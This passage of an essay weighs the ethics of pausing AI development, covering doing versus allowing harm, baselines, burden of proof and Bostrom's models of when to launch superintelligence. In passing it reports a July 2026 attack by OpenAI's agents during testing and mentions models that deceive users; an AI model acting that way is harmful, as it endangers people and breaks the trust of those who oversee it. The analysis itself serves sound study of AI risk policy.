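But a harmful drug endangers mainly the people who take it, and a regulator can withdraw it after the first deaths. The AI disaster that pause advocates fear would also kill people who never used the system, and might leave nobody alive to withdraw the system. A regulator who approves hundreds of drugs can accept a few mistakes if the good drugs save many more people than the harmful ones kill, but other successes could not make up for human extinction.

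Nobody would survive an extinction to hold the legislator responsible, so fear of blame gives her no reason to be too cautious about that risk. That fear could still make her too cautious about smaller disasters, such as a cyberattack that shuts down hospitals.

The medical harm from a pause on AI is also much harder to estimate than the harm from a drug regulator's delay. The regulator delays a particular drug that already has some test results, while a pause delays a system that might help to discover drugs nobody has designed yet.

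Drug law supports the pause side on the burden of proof, since most countries require a company to show that a drug is safe and effective before selling it. But drugs are an exception among new technologies. Belrose argues that pause advocates should bear the burden because governments do not pause most new technologies.

### From letting die to killing

Opponents of a pause argue that delay would mean society fails to save people, but they often describe the deaths as harm the pause does. They say that a pause would "block" cures or "kill" patients. Andreessen shifts from omission to action within one sentence, saying that AI could have prevented the deaths but that someone "prevented" it "from existing".

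This language fits a government that forbids AI development better than a company that stops its own work, because the government stops others from helping, like a man who holds back a lifeguard rather than merely watching a swimmer drown.

"Murder" is too strong a charge even against a government. A murderer normally intends to kill or seriously injure someone, whereas a legislator who votes for a pause intends to prevent a catastrophe and accepts, as a side effect, that cures will come later. AI companies can make the same defense, since they do not intend the catastrophe that pause advocates accuse them of risking.

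It may also be right to hold back a lifeguard whose speedboat would run over other swimmers. Andreessen's accusation therefore depends on how dangerous AI is, and Fortune asked him about the lives that AI might end. His principle could even apply to his own side, because if lobbyists blocked a safety law that would have prevented an AI disaster, by his reasoning they would be guilty of a form of murder.

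## What counts as the baseline

When Andreessen says that preventing AI kills people, he compares a pause with a future in which companies keep developing it. PauseAI, which says that companies are gambling with everyone's future, compares continued development with a world in which they stop. Both comparisons can be accurate because they use different baselines.

Four baselines come up most often. One is today's level of AI capability, with nothing stronger added. Another is today's rate of progress, with systems improving as quickly as they do now. People who argue about laws usually start from what would happen if the state did nothing. People inside an AI company may start from what would happen if their company did nothing while its rivals carried on.

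| Baseline | A pause | Business as usual | A subsidy for AI development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's level of capability | Inaction: capability stays the same | Action: capability rises | Action: capability rises faster |
| Today's rate of progress | Action: progress stops | Inaction: progress continues | Action: progress speeds up |
| The state does nothing | Action: the state forbids training | Inaction: the state leaves companies alone | Action: the state spends money |
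| One developer does nothing | Inaction: the developer stays idle | Action: the developer trains models | Action: the developer trains more models with the money |

A subsidy counts as action in every row, but only if development would otherwise continue at its current pace. If private investment collapsed, a subsidy that replaced it would only maintain that pace. Its supporters could then describe the subsidy as leaving things as they are, even though the state would be spending billions.

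State inaction is also hard to define. A country without an AI law still has patents, copyright, liability rules and perhaps limits on chip exports, which all affect how fast companies build AI. Similarly, if a country abolished its drug regulator, courts and advertising law would still govern drug companies.

Today's level of AI capability has a different weakness as a baseline, because the rest of the world would keep changing even if AI did not. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) denies that humanity is choosing between "a risk-free baseline and a risky AI venture". He notes that about 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and he expects the existential risk from other new technologies to grow. He compares the situation to that of a heart patient who cannot preserve today's health by refusing surgery, because the risk of a fatal attack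 accumulates daily.

This is a good objection to treating the present as safe, but it does not make rapid development the baseline. The patient can refuse surgery this year and have it next year, perhaps from a better surgeon. And the only deaths attributable to a year's pause would be those that AI would have prevented in that time, which may be a small part of the roughly 62 million annual deaths.

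### One law, four descriptions

Suppose a legislature bans training AI models with more than a set amount of computation for one year. As in the earlier invented example, the law lowers the chance of a catastrophe from 3 per cent to 2 per cent and delays by a year a drug that would save 100,000 people annually. Without the law, companies would continue at their present pace.

If the baseline is today's level of capability, the law takes nothing from the patients. The drug does not exist yet, and the 100,000 who die during the year die of a disease they already had, so the law counts as withholding a benefit. If the legislature rejects the law, the companies add a percentage point of risk that today's systems do not pose, and adding that risk counts as a harm.

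If the baseline is today's rate of progress, the drug is already on its way and the law holds it back, so the same 100,000 deaths count as a harm caused by the law. The extra percentage point of risk is also part of that baseline, so a legislature that rejects the law only forgoes the benefit of removing it.

If the baseline is what happens when the state does nothing, the figures stay the same, but the legislators become the ones who act. They harm patients by passing the law or fail to protect the public by rejecting it. If the companies had been about to pause for six months on their own, the law would add only another six months of delay and about 50,000 deaths. Compared with today's rate of progress, the full year's delay would still cause 100,000 deaths.

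Suppose that if only one developer stopped, its rivals would produce the drug one month later. Compared with that outcome, the developer saves about 8,000 people by staying in business and adds a little risk. If it obeys the law, it withholds that benefit and does no harm. But this baseline can hide a large danger. Ten developers could together add the whole percentage point of risk, even though each could truthfully say that its own training adds almost none because the other nine would build similar systems anyway.

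The outcomes have not changed in any of this. With the law, 100,000 more people die of the disease, and without it the chance of catastrophe is one point higher. If L is the value of the outcome with the law, N the value without it and B the value of any baseline, then

(L − B) − (N − B) = L − N.

B cancels, so a person who wants only the better outcome does not need a baseline at all.

The choice of baseline can change the decision of someone who gives harms extra weight. Suppose a legislator counts a harm done as twice as bad as an equal benefit forgone, and values removing one percentage point of risk as much as saving 150,000 lives. If she starts from today's level, the risk counts as a harm and is doubled, so she compares 300,000 with 100,000 and votes for the law. If she starts from today's rate, the loss to patients counts as the harm and is doubled instead, so she compares 150,000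 with 200,000 and votes against it. The baseline decides her vote whenever she values the percentage point at between 50,000 and 200,000 lives.

Outside that range, she votes the same way on either baseline. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, one percentage point of risk is 80 million expected deaths. She would then have to count harms more than 800 times as heavily as forgone benefits before the choice of baseline could make her vote against the law. So the argument about baselines matters most to people who think the risk is small or the catastrophe would be limited.

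### The surgeon and the gun

Two commenters argued about this point under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. One favours accelerating AI and makes an argument much like Matthew Barnett's in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, including the same figure of 10<sup>23</sup> possible future lives. This commenter wrote that a pause would probably do "grave harm" to billions of living people by delaying medical progress. The other objected to that wording and called delayed medical progress "a forgone benefit".

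The accelerationist replied that if somebody stopped the development of a cure for cancer and he then died of the disease, that person would have harmed him, whatever they called it. The critic asked whom a patient could sue. Patients sue a factory whose fumes gave them cancer, but not a scientist who retires a year before she would have found the cure, or an agency that refused her a grant.

The accelerationist then compared a pause law to holding a gun to a surgeon's head to stop him from saving a patient. A government that forbids the work uses force, unlike a scientist who decides not to do it.

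The critic agreed that the gunman harms the patient but denied that force explains why. A surgeon who chooses to walk out halfway through an operation also harms the patient. Forcing a scientist to retire harms her but, in the critic's view, does not harm the people her discoveries would have helped.

After the accelerationist objected that lawsuits were beside the point, the critic conceded that a person who dies does suffer a harm, but said that the disease is responsible for it, so "harm" is the wrong word for what the regulators do. People demand a stronger justification for a policy that harms someone than for one that fails to prevent a harm, so using the word means supporters of regulation have more to justify. The critic preferred to say that regulation "carries a cost of human lives", and noted that Bostrom himself writes of costs. Even this wording, the critic added, makes the speaker's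 preferred policy the default from which everyone else must count losses.

The appeal to lawsuits is the weakest part of the critic's case. Many governments cannot be sued over their laws, even laws that plainly injure people. The surgeon who walks out is liable because he took on a duty to his patient, so the example shows that courts enforce duties, whether someone breaks them by acting or by stopping.

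The forced retirement is more persuasive, but how persuasive depends on how far away the cure is. If a kidnapper seized the scientist the evening before she was to hand a finished cure to a hospital, most people would say he wronged the patients as well as her. They would hesitate to say so if she was twenty years from a discovery she might never have made.

### Preventing someone else from helping

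A poisoner does harm, while a surgeon who stays at home allows it. A man who keeps the surgeon away at gunpoint is harder to classify, because the disease kills the patient but he is the reason it went untreated.

Foot held that a person does harm by starting a harmful sequence of events or keeping it going, and allows harm by failing to step in or by removing an obstacle that was holding the sequence back. On this scheme the gunman comes closer to allowing the death than to causing it, because he did not start the disease and only keeps the obstacle (the surgeon) away. Foot thought the distinction mattered because people usually have a stronger right against interference than a right to help, so it does not excuse the gunman, who interferes with the surgeon.

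In a 1993 paper on withdrawing aid, Jeff McMahan described a man who jumps from a burning building and a firefighter who then quickly sets up a net beneath him. If the man's enemy drags the net away, the enemy kills him, but if the firefighter moves it to catch two other people, the firefighter lets him die, because he is withdrawing aid that he was providing. McMahan therefore asks who provided the aid, whether it was already working, and whether it needed more effort from that person.

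Fiona Woollard, in *Doing and Allowing Harm* (2015), puts more weight on ownership. Someone who takes away a protection the victim owns does harm, while someone who stops using his own resources to protect the victim only allows it. Matthew Hanser argued in 1999 that preventing people from being saved is a category of its own, neither killing nor letting die. Shelly Kagan, in *The Limits of Morality* (1989), doubted that any line between doing and allowing could both match common judgements and deserve the moral weight people give it.

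A pause law resembles the case of the enemy with the net in some respects. The state uses force to stop companies from supplying treatments they would have provided, rather than withdrawing help of its own. A state that refuses to subsidise AI research only keeps its own money, as the firefighter takes back his own net, and on McMahan's and Woollard's accounts it allows deaths that it might have prevented.

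But the net was already in place when the enemy dragged it away. A law against training new models stops work on an unbuilt system that might later help find drugs nobody has designed yet. Patients also have no claim to own those drugs. The critic in the thread similarly said that people have no right to the results of scientists' labour unless the public has already paid for it. A law that ordered hospitals to stop using an effective drug because an AI system designed it would be much closer to dragging the net away.

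The surgeon comparison also leaves out the reason for the law, which is the danger to other people. The gunman isn't protecting anyone. A legislator who fears a catastrophe is more like someone who holds back a lifeguard because the lifeguard's speedboat would run over other swimmers.

The accelerationist has good reason to distinguish a compulsory halt from a scientist's own decision to retire. But even if the halt is a harm, whether it is wrong depends on how dangerous the work is. The accelerationist admits elsewhere in the thread that the case for acceleration depends largely on the risk being low.

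### Who has to prove what

The critic's worry about an "extra burden" involves the burden of proof, which determines which side prevails when the evidence is inconclusive. Training continues if advocates of a pause carry that burden and stops if developers carry it, so each rule protects a different baseline.

Two principles assign the burden of proof in opposite ways. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty was no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. This is a mild form of the precautionary principle, and it leaves open who must prove what. A group of scientists and campaigners who met at Wingspread in Wisconsin in 1998 went further and put the burden on whoever proposes a new activity. Applied to AI, their version keeps capability at today's level until those who want to raise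 it show that doing so is safe.

The philosopher Max More proposed the proactionary principle in 2004 as an alternative to the precautionary principle. It puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict a technology and requires them to count what people would lose from the restriction. Its baseline is a world where people are free to innovate, which for AI is roughly what happens if the state does nothing.

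Neither principle can justify its own baseline. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected that a strong precautionary principle rules out every option when all of them carry risks. A pause might delay cures or let a less careful country take the lead, so the principle would forbid pausing too. In practice, people avoid this result by looking for dangers only in the option they already regard as the new one.

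In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, Belrose asks pause advocates to make their case first, and also thinks people should support a moratorium only if its benefits clearly and significantly outweigh its costs. A commenter under the post called this an invalid deduction, arguing that a pause is justified if its expected benefits exceed its expected costs by any amount. The commenter saw little evidence in governments leaving most technologies alone, since they may have been wrong to do so and few other technologies could do as much damage.

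Another commenter defended the higher standard with an example. A national leader wants to censor a professor whose views seem worthless, and an adviser calculates that censorship would do slightly more good than harm. The leader should probably still refrain, because the adviser may have missed something, such as other professors becoming afraid to speak, and a general rule against censorship guards against such mistakes. The commenter thought a rule against banning technologies on abstract grounds worked the same way, and asked whether anyone would have paused bicycles until someone proved them safe.

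The commenter who wanted an even-handed test replied that the calculation should account for these worries. If past estimates have usually understated the losses from bans, the analyst should raise the estimate, allow for more uncertainty, and then compare the two sides as before. Suppose a pause seems to bring benefits worth 110 and losses worth 100, but such estimates have typically missed losses worth 20. The corrected losses are 120, so the pause fails the test without any special burden of proof. If the analyst then also demands a wide margin, she penalises the pause twice for the same possible mistake.

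That reply works well when the analyst knows the size and direction of the usual error. When she doesn't, which is often, a fixed rule may lead to better decisions than a number she has made up to represent her doubts, but the rule has to suit the case. Barnett, in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, expects society to regulate AI too heavily because he thinks it has tended to regulate other technologies too heavily. This is evidence about how governments behave, and it deserves some weight. It is weaker evidence about a technology that might kill everyone, because no technology in the record has done so.

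The same reasoning counts against some pause advocates. The 2023 letter asked for systems that are "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", a standard that also requires one side, here the case for development, to win by more than a narrow margin. An even-handed test would let developers go ahead with a system that was probably but not certainly safe, as long as the expected benefits exceeded the expected harm. Advocates can justify a stricter standard if the possible harm is irreversible, as extinction would be, because a legislature could later repeal a pause. Irreversibility is also a fact about the outcomes, so an analyst can include it in the comparison by giving credit to choices that leave other choices open.

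### What a comparison of outcomes leaves open

Two people may describe the same one-year halt to AI development as "blocking cures" and "removing a danger". A full list of what would happen with and without the law requiring the halt resolves the part of their dispute that is only about wording. They must still argue about how many cures the halt would delay and how much risk it would remove. The list also shows when someone has counted the losses from one choice and left out the losses from the other.

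People who agree on the whole list can still disagree about what to do. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* compared two bargains that have the same expected effect on people alive today. In the first, launching superintelligence has some chance of killing everyone, and otherwise everyone lives far longer. In the second, the launch is certain to kill that same percentage of people, and the rest live far longer. If the figure is 20 per cent, each person has a one in five chance of dying either way. The commenter found the second bargain horrible and argued that the first is no better. For anyone who cares about future generations, the commenter added, the first is worse because it might leave none.

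Bostrom answered that there may be reasons to treat killing a random part of the population differently from "allowing technological progress to continue", even if the two had the same outcomes on every measure. His answer relies on a distinction between doing and allowing, and "allowing" fits only if progress is what happens when nobody intervenes. The word fits from a regulator's point of view, but not for the engineers who launch the system, because the launch is their own act.

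A comparison of outcomes also doesn't determine who has the right to choose. Another commenter complained that Bostrom's surgery comparison gives the patient's decision to a utilitarian planner. Bostrom replied that in surgery the patient presumably decides, and that an analysis of the options can inform whoever decides. But unlike a heart patient, who can refuse an operation, nobody can refuse to be affected by superintelligence, so the question of consent remains even if everyone accepts the figures.

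Responsibility is also a separate question. If a pause proves to be a mistake, the families of patients who died during it might reasonably demand an explanation from the legislators, and perhaps compensation. Whether they are owed either depends on what the legislators could have known and on what the state owes to sick people. The number of deaths is relevant to both claims, but as many patients would have died if the companies had stopped voluntarily, and the families would then have a much weaker complaint.

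## Models that weigh the cost of delay against the risk of building

A model measures the harm from building AI and the harm from delaying it in the same units, such as deaths or years of life, and multiplies each loss by its probability. A death therefore counts the same whether someone caused it or allowed it. A person who thinks caused deaths are worse can count each one twice, but she has to include that weight in the calculation, where other people can see how much it changes the result.

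In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom builds a series of models that weigh the harm of delaying superintelligence against the risk of building it. He takes a person-affecting view, which here means counting only the interests of people who already exist, and leaves future generations for a separate analysis.

### Launch now or never

Bostrom's models follow his comparison of superintelligence with risky heart surgery. In the simplest one, the only choices are to launch superintelligence now or never.

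Without superintelligence, he gives the average person alive today 40 more years. This is roughly world life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). With superintelligence, he supposes that medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That risk is about 0.07 per cent, which works out at an average of 1,400 more years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

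(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97 per cent.

The general rule also covers the quality of life. Let m₀ and m₁ be the yearly risk of death before and after a successful launch, and let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after. Launching is better than never launching if

x < 1 − (q₀m₁)/(q₁m₀).

If life after the launch is twice as good, the limit rises to 98.6 per cent. But if life expectancy rises only from 40 years to 60, the limit falls to 33 per cent, or 67 per cent if life is also twice as good.

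The 97 per cent figure therefore depends mainly on the assumption that AI would stop ageing. Someone who expects AI to cure several cancers but not stop ageing should accept much less risk. The rule also gives strange results for very long lives. If success meant a million years of life, launching would be worthwhile under the rule with a 1 in 25,000 chance of success, and hardly anyone would take that bet.

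### How long to wait

Few people want to launch superintelligence tomorrow or give it up forever, so Bostrom also works out how long to wait while researchers make it safer. Each year of waiting lowers the chance that the launch kills everyone, but some people die before they can benefit. If the launch happens t years from now, the average person can expect to live another

E(t) = (1 − e<sup>−m₀t</sup>)/m₀ + e<sup>−m₀t</sup>(1 − p₀e<sup>−rt</sup>)/m₁

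years, where p₀ is the risk of catastrophe today and r is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The part before the plus sign is the time people live before the launch. The part after it multiplies the chance of surviving until the launch by the chance that the launch succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow.

E(t) is highest when the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). If researchers cut the risk by 10 per cent a year, this threshold is about 19 per cent, so someone who puts today's risk at 5 per cent should launch at once. She should wait 8 months if she puts it at 20 per cent, and 9.4 years if she puts it at 50 per cent.

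Slower safety progress can shorten the best delay in Bostrom's model. Starting from a 50 per cent risk, the best delay is 3.9 years if researchers halve the risk every year, because they soon finish most of the work. If they cut it by 1 per cent a year, the best choice is to launch at once, since the small gain in safety would not justify the deaths during the wait. A reader who reprogrammed the model confirmed its results but found a misprint in one extreme case. With a 95 per cent risk that falls by 1 per cent a year, the best delay is 31.4 years, not the 14.3 in Bostrom's table.

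Bostrom then changes what people care about. Each row of this table keeps the assumptions of the row above it and adds another.

| Assumption | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | No delay |
| Later years count for less (3% a year) | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
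| Life after the launch is twice as good | No delay | 6.7 years | No delay |
| People are averse to risk | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

Discounting later years lengthens the delay because the extra centuries lose most of their value, while dying soon remains nearly as bad. A better life after the launch makes people more impatient. Risk aversion makes them more cautious, because most people would refuse a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. Bostrom takes the degree of risk aversion from research on how people value extra years of life.

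The results depend heavily on these preferences. In the right-hand column, a 3 per cent discount rate changes the best delay from zero to 29 years, and assuming a better life afterwards changes it back to zero. The launch can also still be very dangerous after the best delay. In the bottom row, it would have a 21 per cent chance of killing everyone even after a delay of 8.4 years.

### A pause between building and launching

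So far, researchers have reduced the risk at a steady rate. Bostrom thinks they would learn much faster once they had the finished system to study, and would then run out of easy improvements. In one of his scenarios, the system is five years away and researchers cut the risk by 10 per cent a year until it exists, then at an annual rate of 70 per cent for 3.6 months, 25 per cent for the next year, 10 per cent for the five years after that, and 2 per cent from then on.

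If the risk is 50 per cent today, it will be about 30 per cent when the system is ready. The best pause then lasts 1.3 years and brings the risk down to about 15 per cent. If the risk is 20 per cent today, the best pause lasts only 3.6 months.

Bostrom also lets the decision-maker speed up the system's development. In the 20 per cent case, the best plan is to build the system immediately, pause for 1.3 years, and launch 3.7 years before the system would otherwise have been ready. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The risk at launch is slightly higher, about 10 per cent instead of 8, but fewer people die waiting.

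This plan depends on the burst of fast progress, which puts a number on Belrose's argument about learning from real systems. Bostrom chose that number as an illustration. The plan also assumes that the danger begins at launch, but the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents showed that a system can do harm during testing.

Developers could also let the length of the pause depend on the results of safety tests. Bostrom adds a test each time the risk falls by another 20 per cent, and the chance of failing it equals the current risk. For a decision-maker who starts out unsure how dangerous the system is, these tests lengthen the average pause in the same scenario from 1.5 to 3.0 years and cut the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 per cent. In another scenario, they let developers launch two years sooner on average, at a slightly higher risk.

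Bostrom warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good. If it came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause later, when a pause would help more. An exemption for national security would push AI work into military programmes with less public oversight. Under a treaty, some countries might cheat or accuse others of cheating. Bostrom also shares Belrose's fear that enforcement could lead to tyranny.

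A short pause could also become permanent. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps putting it off. The officials in charge might always be healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades.

Bostrom finds a pause relatively attractive when the leading developer uses up its lead on extra precautions. Such a pause ends by itself when a rival catches up. But he puts current leads at a few months, which is long enough for the 3.6-month pause but not the 1.3-year one. A longer pause would need rivals to cooperate, and he thinks the United States and China might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors to check. He does not recommend a particular policy based on his models.

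### The break-even for a one-year delay

A simpler calculation shows how much a year's delay must reduce extinction risk to be worthwhile. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day amounts to about 62 million a year, or 0.76 per cent of a world population of 8.2 billion. If a successful launch would end nearly all deaths straight away, delaying it by a year would lead to about 62 million more deaths. Each percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 82 million expected deaths, so the delay benefits people now alive only if it cuts the risk by more than about 0.76 percentage points. If success prevented only a tenth of deaths, a cut of 0.08 points would be enough.

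Someone who counts a death caused by AI as twice as bad as a death from disease would halve the reduction in risk needed to justify a year's delay, from 0.76 points to 0.38. The act-omission distinction matters here only if a year's delay would cut the risk by between 0.38 and 0.76 points.

The calculation assumes that the launch would succeed. If the launch has a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone, launching a year earlier saves a fifth fewer people on average, and the break-even falls to about 0.6 percentage points. The calculation also leaves out anything a delay might change besides the launch date and the risk, such as which country launches first.

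The break-even calculation also counts deaths rather than years of life. This hardly matters if survivors would live for 1,400 years, because a child and an 80-year-old would lose about the same number of years by dying. It matters more if AI only cures some diseases of old age. If each cured patient gains 10 years and the average victim of an extinction loses 40, the break-even for preventing a tenth of deaths falls from 0.08 points to about 0.02.

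Bostrom's own models make delay look much more harmful than a death rate of 0.76 per cent a year would. To get an average of 40 more years of life, he gives everyone a constant 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year. Among 8.2 billion people, that would mean about 205 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the number that follows from his daily figure. The average is reasonable, but a constant risk puts too many deaths in the early years because it makes a child as likely to die next year as a 90-year-old. Most people alive today are young or middle-aged and will die decades from now.

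This gap changes Bostrom's results, though he does not discuss it and the critics discussed below attack other assumptions. With a death rate of 0.76 per cent in his formula, the maximum risk at which launching is justified falls from about 19 per cent to 6 per cent. Someone who starts with a 20 per cent risk that falls by 10 per cent a year should then wait about 11 years instead of 8 months. The right answer is somewhat less than 11 years, because today's population would age during the wait and die at a rising rate. For waits of several decades, Bostrom's original death rate may be too low, since most of the people still alive would be old.

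The assumed death rate matters most when the risk is moderate. If the risk is 10 per cent and researchers can cut it by a tenth in a year, a year's delay removes one percentage point. That justifies waiting if 0.76 per cent of people die each year, but not if 2.5 per cent do.

These averages also don't show where people's interests conflict. A patient with a 20 per cent chance of dying this year might reasonably want to launch now even if waiting would cut the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points. A healthy 20-year-old loses almost nothing by waiting a year, since her risk of death is already as low as Bostrom expects it to be after a successful launch. Bostrom argues that policymakers who give priority to the worst off should launch earlier, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait. The argument is weaker for poor people who are young and healthy,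 because they could lose decades of life in a catastrophe.

### Growth against extinction risk

The same kind of model can include income. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones studies how long society should run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer, as Bostrom notes in his summary of earlier research in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

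Suppose, as an invented example, that income grows by 10 per cent a year while an AI runs, with a 1 per cent yearly chance that everyone dies. At some point society switches the AI off and keeps the higher income. Let c be income as a multiple of today's. Ana's wellbeing in a year is 6 + ln c, and Ben's is 7 − 1/c. At today's income, both have a wellbeing of 6 and value a small raise equally. But Ben's wellbeing can never rise above 7, while Ana's has no upper limit.

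Ana would run the AI for 40 years to maximise her expected wellbeing after the switch-off. Her income would grow 55-fold, and she would accept a 33 per cent chance of extinction. Ben would stop after four and a half years, with an income 57 per cent higher and a total risk of about 4 per cent. Both have the same technology and place the same value on their present lives.

Jones also considers an AI that lowers death rates, which greatly increases the total risk worth accepting. Ben would accept at most a 1 in 7 chance of immediate death, about 14 per cent, in exchange for unlimited wealth, but up to 57 per cent if the same AI also doubled his remaining years. The limit rises so much because the added years are worth as much to him as the ones he already expected, while extra money is worth less to him the more he has.

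Lost income is a weaker argument against a pause than lost lives, at least for people who already live comfortably. Poor families have more to gain, but society could give them more money without building superintelligence.

### Counting future people

Bostrom reached a very different conclusion in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), where he counted everyone who might ever live. On that view, even a very long delay in technological development can be worthwhile if it lowers existential risk. If humanity could flourish for a billion years, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth as much as 10 million years of that future, far more than a delay of a few decades would lose.

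Waiting can still be dangerous, because something else might destroy humanity first. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, modelled how much AI risk would have to rise to cancel the benefit of getting safe AI sooner, assuming that safe AI would make the other risks negligible. It used a survey of participants at a Future of Humanity Institute conference, whose median estimate was a 19 per cent chance of human extinction by 2100, including 5 percentage points from AI. If the other 14 points are spread evenly over the 85 years from 2015, each year of waiting adds about 0.165 percentage points of risk from other causes.

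Someone who cares only about humanity's long-term future would worry about extinction rather than individual deaths, so that figure can replace the death rate in Bostrom's formula. With safety progress of 10 per cent a year, society should launch the AI when its risk has fallen to about 1.5 per cent. Starting from 20 per cent, that would take roughly 24 years. The survey figures are guesses, but the true values would have to be much higher to shorten the wait to a few months.

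In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Matthew Barnett objects that counting future lives in this way could justify almost any sacrifice by people who exist now, based on guesses about the distant future. If 10<sup>23</sup> people might live in the future, cutting extinction risk by one in a trillion would save 100 billion expected lives, more than twelve times the number of people alive today.

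This is a good reason to distrust arguments that rest on tiny changes in risk, but many pause advocates expect large ones. If a year's delay would cut the risk from AI by more than 0.76 percentage points, it benefits people now alive, even assuming that success would end nearly all deaths. If it would cut the risk by less than about 0.165 points, it is not worthwhile even for someone who cares only about humanity's survival. Counting future people changes whether a delay is worthwhile only when the reduction falls between those figures.

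### Disputed assumptions

Several readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* rejected its person-affecting view. One argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom's rule would not quite imply that, because for a prize of 1,400 years it requires at least a 3 per cent chance of success, and no earlier generation had such a chance. Bostrom replied that he does not endorse the person-affecting view on its own, but thinks it may form part of a more plausible one.

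People alive today may also want humanity to survive them. Another reader kept Bostrom's model but assumed that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If the risk of extinction at launch starts at 20 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, this assumption lengthens the wait from 8 months to 11 years. Life expectancy falls from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the chance of extinction at launch falls from about 19 per cent to 6. Life expectancy changes little around the launch date that maximises it, so a modest concern for future generations leads to a much lower risk of extinction.

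An accelerationist doubted that most people care even that much, pointing to falling birth rates and to voters who keep choosing cheap fossil fuels over a stable climate. In one survey, participants asked the question in its plainest form did not judge human extinction to be uniquely bad. A critic answered that caring less about future people is different from being indifferent to extinction. The critic thought practically any politician would call universal infertility a catastrophe, even if everyone now alive went on to live happily.

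The infertility case tests the right thing, because nobody alive dies early and only the future is lost. But neither the critic's prediction of what politicians would say nor the survey responses show how many years of their own lives people would give up.

Medical progress without superintelligence would also weaken the case for hurrying. If existing methods or specialised AI slowed ageing, fewer people would die during a pause. Bostrom imagines the rate of age-related decline dropping by 90 per cent within five years. About as many people would then die during 50 years of safety work as would die now during a wait of less than 10 years. In the scenario with a system five years away and a 50 per cent risk today, the best pause would grow from 1.3 to 6.1 years if death rates fell to the 1-in-1,400 level before the launch.

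A reader complained that Bostrom examines safety progress in great detail but never estimates how likely a breakthrough in longevity medicine is. Bostrom agreed that better longevity medicine would justify a slower approach, but noted that progress so far has been slow. He added that AI short of superintelligence might speed up that progress, and took this as a reason for any pause to come as late as possible. The possibility of faster progress from such AI also supports the pause advocates' proposal to build specialised medical tools first.

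Other critics objected that the model includes no outcome worse than death. One feared that powerful people would align AI with their own wishes and use it to dominate everyone else forever. Bostrom's rule sets the loss from failure at 40 years of life. If some failures meant centuries of servitude, the acceptable risk would be lower. Medicine that keeps people alive for 1,400 years would make those failures worse by prolonging the servitude.

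The rate of safety progress is the hardest input to defend. Bostrom tries values from zero to 99 per cent a year and finds that very long waits are best only when the risk starts very high and progress is fairly slow. Estimates of this rate differ, and the best delay changes with them. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is close to Bostrom's case of a 20 per cent risk that falls by 90 per cent a year, where the best delay is 1.3 years. Lifland expects safety to take many years of slowdown. At slower rates, the best delay can be decades or zero, depending on the starting risk and how people value later years.

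Nobody has measured how fast the chance of extinction falls. Researchers can count how often a model deceives its users or fails a safety test, and they can track any decline. To estimate how much that decline changes the chance of extinction, they would need to know how laboratory failures relate to a catastrophe that has never happened.

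## Laboratory experiments on omission bias and status quo bias

In Bostrom's models, a death counts the same whether someone caused it or allowed it. Many people treat the two cases differently, and psychologists have been measuring this difference since the 1980s, mostly by asking students to judge short invented stories.

### Blame for acts and omissions

Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, gave 57 students a story about John, a tennis player who is about to face a much stronger opponent, Ivan. John knows that Ivan is allergic to cayenne pepper and that the restaurant's house dressing contains it. In one ending, John recommends the dressing. In another, Ivan orders it himself and John keeps quiet. Ivan falls ill either way, as John hoped. Thirty-seven students (65 per cent) thought John less immoral when he kept quiet, and only one thought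 the opposite. In a second story, a witness to a car accident either lies to the police or says nothing, and 68 per cent judged her silence less harshly than her lie.

Recommending the dressing might show a stronger wish to do harm, which would justify judging John more harshly. To test this, the researchers gave 36 people a version in which John is about to recommend the dressing when Ivan orders it unprompted. Of the 33 who said John's intention was the same whether or not he spoke, 10 still thought him worse when he spoke, so perceived intention cannot explain the whole difference. Many students in the first experiment said that John did more to cause the illness when he recommended the dressing.

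The bias was much weaker when people had to choose. Another 48 students rated two options for a patient with an infection. The risk of brain damage was 20 per cent with no treatment and 15 per cent with treatment. They rated doing nothing higher in only 13 per cent of comparisons. When the researchers swapped the risks, students preferred the more dangerous treatment in 2 per cent of comparisons. Someone might therefore blame an AI company more than a passive legislator for the same disaster, and still choose whichever policy made the disaster less likely.

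### The vaccination experiments

In *Reluctance to vaccinate* (Ritov and Baron, 1990), 53 students considered a disease that kills 10 in every 10,000 children. A vaccine prevents the disease, but its side effects kill some children. The students named the highest death rate from side effects at which the government should make the vaccine compulsory. Anyone who wanted only to minimise deaths would accept 9 in 10,000, but just 9 per cent of students went that high. Most named a figure from 1 to 8, and 23 per cent named zero.

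When the students learned that the vaccine would kill only children who would have died of the disease anyway, 47 per cent now accepted the maximum. Since the number of deaths was the same, many of them had been troubled by the prospect of killing children who would otherwise have lived.

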